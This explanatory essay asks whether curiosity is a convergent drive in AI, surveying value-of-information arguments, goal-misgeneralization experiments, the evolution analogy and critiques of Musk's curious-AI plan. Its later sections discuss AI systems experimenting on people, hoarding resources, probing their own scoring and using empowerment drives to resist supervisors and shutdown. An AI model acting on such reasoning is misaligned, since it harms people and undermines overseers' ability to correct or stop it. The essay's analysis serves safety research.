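*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, is part of the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book. It argues that a mind could do the same work by estimating the value of information, a standard quantity in decision theory. If U measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goals, a is an action and o is an answer the agent might get, the value of asking is

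VOI = 𝔼_o [ max_a 𝔼(U | a, o) ] − max_a 𝔼(U | a)

The first term is what the agent can expect if it gets the answer before choosing, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now.

Suppose an odd patch of ground has a 5% chance of hiding treasure worth 100, and digging costs 10. Digging without checking first has an expected value of 5 − 10 = −5, so an agent would leave the patch alone and get 0. A perfect metal detector would let it dig only when the treasure was there, for an expected value of 0.05 × (100 − 10) = 4.5. The agent should therefore use the detector if using it costs less than 4.5.

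Learning the result of a coin toss has zero value if no decision depends on it, however unpredictable the toss is, and the same is true of reading a library of irrelevant facts. Calculating the value of information this way takes the agent's goal into account, which the formulas for curiosity do not, so an agent that uses it avoids both the noisy TV and the machine that plays endless new tunes.

One objection is that people often discover useful things they could not have foreseen, so no calculation would have told them to look. The supplement's reply is that a mind could learn from past cases how often this happens. If one odd patch in 500 has turned out to hide something worth 1,000, an inspection is worth 2 on average, and the mind can investigate whenever it would lose less than that by doing so. It could always check a strange squawk in the bathroom, but check a discoloured patch of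 soil only when it would lose little by looking.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that human curiosity is especially good at leading people to useful knowledge. People were long satisfied with the idea that Thor threw lightning bolts, and students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of how lightning works. Curiosity also draws people to puzzle games. Natural selection has not had time to adjust the drive to modern science.

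A mind that explores only as a means would also stop exploring once more exploration no longer served its goal. The supplement describes a hypothetical superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then use the rest to make the best one. A human would find the repetition unbearably dull, but an AI without a drive for novelty would have no reason to mind it.

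### Where the two arguments conflict

Byrnes, Soares and Yudkowsky agree that a sufficiently intelligent AI could explore well without a curiosity drive, and that such a drive would not make it care about people. They differ more about how an AI would become that intelligent.

Surveying many past discoveries and generalising from them takes a mind that is already quite capable, whereas a learner at the start of training may have no useful estimate of what it would gain by looking behind a door. Sorg and colleagues' worm-hunting agents illustrate the difference, since a reward for variety helped those that planned a few steps ahead but not those that could plan all the way to the worm.

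Planning around the value of information also depends on the agent's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues' simplified agent maximised expected reward, which takes that value into account, but after one failure it could permanently give up an action that would have brought reward later. A curiosity drive might have kept it trying. This supports Byrnes, but only for agents whose beliefs are poor enough to make such mistakes common.

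But training may not need curiosity either. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing, because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. Engineers can copy one robot's trained network into thousands of others, and the robots can pool what they learn. A large fleet with a little random variation may then discover enough without any individual robot being curious. AI systems can also learn from records of what people have already tried.

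Language models get much of their ability from training on human text, which uses no curiosity term. When Dai and colleagues added an exploration bonus to later training, the best schedule raised average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. That gain is useful, but it hardly suggests that training fails without the bonus. Byrnes's expectation is better supported for agents that must learn mostly from their own experience.

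The supplement also discusses whether an AI would keep a drive it already had, but this argument is less secure. It argues that an AI with no taste for curiosity would not add one, even if someone promised that curiosity would feel wonderful. For example, an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes could correctly predict that a happier version of itself would be glad of the change, but it would refuse because it would also predict fewer cubes.

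The supplement adds that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. By the reasoning about the cubes, though, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would predict less discovery after the replacement, so it would refuse too. Soares and Yudkowsky partly allow for this in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards efficiency unless the AI prefers to investigate in an emotional way. In another footnote, they accept that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though these would probably be unlike human curiosity.

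An advanced AI is more likely to keep a curiosity drive if the drive has become one of the policy's own goals than if it is only a term in the training reward. Engineers can delete a drive that exists only in the reward, and the AI has no particular reason to object. But if the policy itself has come to value exploration, deleting the term leaves that goal in place, and the AI may want to keep it.

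### How exploration could become a goal

A policy could acquire such a goal without a curiosity term in its reward. Suppose finding new places is a good way to find task reward in every training environment. Training strengthens whatever in the policy led to success, which might be a tendency to explore when exploring helps with the task, or a tendency to explore regardless. Both tendencies earn the same reward when exploring always helps, so the reward cannot determine which one the policy learns.

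Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated a similar ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made this failure much less common.

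In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still collected more than it could use. This example is closer to the worry about curiosity, because a key, like information, is useful only for what it lets the agent do next.

These were small networks from several years ago, but Che and Wu's language models also kept pursuing a displayed payoff in new kinds of task.

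None of these experiments concerned curiosity. The goals were a place on the right, a supply of keys and a number on a display. The experiments show that a policy can learn to pursue something that only accompanied or led to success in training, so a policy could acquire exploration as a goal, but how likely this is remains unknown from these results. A novelty bonus also usually fades during training, and if exploration then no longer leads to reward, further training should weaken the habit.

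Given the 2% result, engineers could take the precaution of including some training situations where exploring reveals nothing useful and worsens performance. They would need to test the trained policy in situations of a different kind, since it might learn only to recognise the training examples.

### What people's own drives suggest

Human evolution is the usual example of a drive that outlives its purpose. The argument is that natural selection optimised people for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of their genes that they pass on or help others pass on, yet people use contraception. An AI trained for one thing might likewise end up pursuing something else.

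Kaj Sotala thinks this argument misdescribes natural selection. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not selection's target. In his peppered moth example, if 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed and survivors have 300 offspring on average, the fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If a gene for dark wings raises survival to 1.33% in a sooty town, its carriers have a fitness of about 4. Because selection favours dark moths there but light ones when the air clears, Sotala concludes that it had no constant target.

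He adds that the same equations would apply if he bred moths to be light because he liked the colour. It would be odd to say he was breeding them for fitness. One reply is that a breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild a colour spreads only because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Reproduction is then still a reasonable name for what natural selection favours, even though the traits that achieve it keep changing. The disagreement is partly about words, and on either description a drive can lose its old effects in a new environment.

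Sotala also argues that people have changed less than the contraception example suggests. Besides a desire for sex, they evolved desires to have children and care for them, which have always competed with other desires. Before modern contraception, people limited their families by other means. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents disposed of about one child in five, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, 78% of people had children or wanted them.

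He accepts that a drive can have different consequences when circumstances change, whatever process created it, but rejects the stronger conclusion that we should expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares similarly separates a claim he hopes is uncontroversial, that people trade fitness off against other things, from a bolder one. He argues that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness.

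A stable drive can still produce very different behaviour if it is abstract. Breathing involves nearly the same movements everywhere, but a desire for knowledge can lead people to taste plants, study mathematics or launch rockets, depending on their circumstances. An AI's curiosity could likewise stay the same while its new abilities led it to do things nobody had seen in training.

The persistence of human drives is not reassuring about curiosity, because if drives usually survive a change of environment, a curiosity drive from training might survive too. Sotala suggests, more hopefully, that an AI trained only on human values might keep them as reliably as people keep wanting children. That comparison doesn't cover an AI trained with a curiosity bonus, which would have been trained on more than human values.

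*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* raises a different objection, that human intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's measure, since there are far more people than there were ancestral apes. If intelligence commonly destroyed fitness, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out. This is a fair reply to the claim that people have already failed by evolution's standard. But past success is weak evidence about what would happen if, for example, people uploaded their minds and stopped using DNA.

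AI training is also quite different from evolution, because engineers can inspect an AI, change its reward halfway through training and test it in invented situations. Sotala is wary of drawing strong conclusions about AI from the analogy between the two and thinks there are more direct arguments for concern. Human evolution is good evidence that a drive can persist after its effects change, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in AI or how much harm it would do.

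### Musk's proposal to make AI curious

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he described a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI as the safest kind to build (Fortune, 2023). He expected it to favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The alternative, programming morality into the AI, raised the question of whose morality to choose. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), which quotes these remarks, is sympathetic to that concern but argues against the plan.

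Musk developed the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said wiping out humanity would give an AI only slightly more robots or solar cells, while destroying the information people carry and any chance of seeing how they develop. He also said people could not expect to control something vastly smarter than themselves, so the best they could do was try to give it good values. He presented all this as a matter of probability.

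Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview broadcast that October, reports that Musk still recommends curiosity as a foundation for safe AI. It compares people under a superintelligence to chimpanzees that humans watch from a distance in a nature reserve.

The best argument for the plan is that people have a long history, keep producing new ideas and could not be recovered once lost. If leaving them alone took only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, a modest interest in them might be enough for it to spare them. That interest could also last, since an AI that had learned everything about a rock might still have more to learn from people.

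Comparing humanity with rocks makes the case look better than it is, because an AI that maximised what it learned would compare humanity with every other use of the same resources. Patel asked Musk why such an AI would not find its own creations more interesting. Musk replied that identical robots would add little, and Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds. The blogger Zvi likewise objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that valued variety could build varied AIs.

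Being interested in something also does not imply caring about its welfare. Astral Codex Ten notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. If watching people live freely yielded 1 unit of information per day and experimenting on them yielded 10, an AI that cared only about information would experiment, even if it would never choose to wipe people out.

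A superintelligence might also lose interest in people. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats, observed them and moved on to other experiments. A superintelligence could similarly study a few thousand people, simulate the rest with little computation and have no further use for living ones. People's safety would depend on whether they kept supplying enough new information to hold its interest, which is uncertain.

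Calling an AI "curious" also doesn't specify what it is rewarded for. Astral Codex Ten suggests that some boring object would probably satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than people do. For example, a noisy TV would satisfy an AI rewarded for prediction error, and endless easy trivia would satisfy one rewarded for learning progress. An AI that wanted a complete and accurate picture of the world might prefer a simpler world, since, as Zvi notes, "nowhere" is the easiest answer to the question of where humanity will go.

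A truth-seeking AI would not necessarily be kind to people. When Patel observed that scientists under the Nazis and the Soviets had made real discoveries, Musk answered that a scientist can be stuck in a system without believing in it. That may be true of particular people, but it doesn't show that knowing physics makes anyone kind. An AI could understand what hurts people and use that knowledge in its experiments.

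If an AI reliably follows orders, its operators can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop, but an AI whose overriding goal is curiosity may ignore them. Making an AI follow orders reliably is an unsolved problem, though Musk's plan needs an equally reliable way to instil one precise kind of curiosity.

### What the drives have done and what they might do

The possible harms have very different amounts of evidence behind them. The table separates behaviour that researchers have observed from predictions about advanced AI.

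| Consequence | Observed so far | Argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | Agents neglect their task for noise, useless gadgets or a button that empties their needs | An advanced AI spends its time on endless trivia |
| Risky experiments | A game-playing agent repeatedly jumps over a deadly skull | An AI endangers itself or people to see what happens |
| Resource use | Simulated agents use up training steps and ammunition | An AI takes land, energy or materials from people for its research |
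| Pursuit of control | Agents call up noise that they can trigger themselves, though for its novelty | An AI with an empowerment drive resists limits and shutdown |

Wasted effort is the best-established risk and often the least dangerous, since an AI stuck watching a noisy screen is mainly useless. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives some theoretical support for the risk of dangerous exploration, but only for agents that meet its demanding standard of success. Large-scale resource use is a prediction based on the idea that an AI could learn more with more instruments and computers. How far it would go depends on how heavily the AI weighs the drive relative to its other goals and on whether the reward runs out.

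Removing an AI's curiosity drive would not remove all of these risks, because the AI would still run a dangerous experiment if it expected the results to serve another goal. The agents that METR investigated, for example, may have wanted to understand their scoring only to get a better score. Removing the drive would eliminate only the AI's reason to seek information that serves no other purpose.

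### A drive for control

An empowerment drive is more worrying in principle, because it rewards influence directly. An agent that can move to any of four neighbouring cells has 2 bits of empowerment. If a supervisor blocks half its moves at random, leaving it where it is, its empowerment falls to 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit. Getting rid of the supervisor would double its reward. Switching the agent off would reduce its empowerment to zero, because its actions could no longer affect what it observes.

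Many drives, including curiosity and empowerment, would give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could collect no more reward afterwards. A curious agent might still accept a supervisor who never got in the way of its research. But an agent rewarded for empowerment loses reward whenever someone narrows its options, even by removing ones it would never use.

This follows from the definition, but it does not show that a real agent would try to take over. The agent would have to understand that the supervisor limited it, see a way to change that and plan far enough ahead to benefit. It might also settle for an easier source of reward, such as Belikov's switch, which would offer about 10 bits if it had 1,000 settings. An agent that planned far enough ahead would still have a reason to stop people from taking the switch away.

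There is also little evidence that training would produce such a drive. The searches over reward functions did not select a general drive for control. An AI could still seek control as a means to some other goal, just as it could seek information without being curious. Engineers could avoid rewarding control directly by leaving empowerment out of the reward, but they would still have to check what the AI did when control was useful to it.
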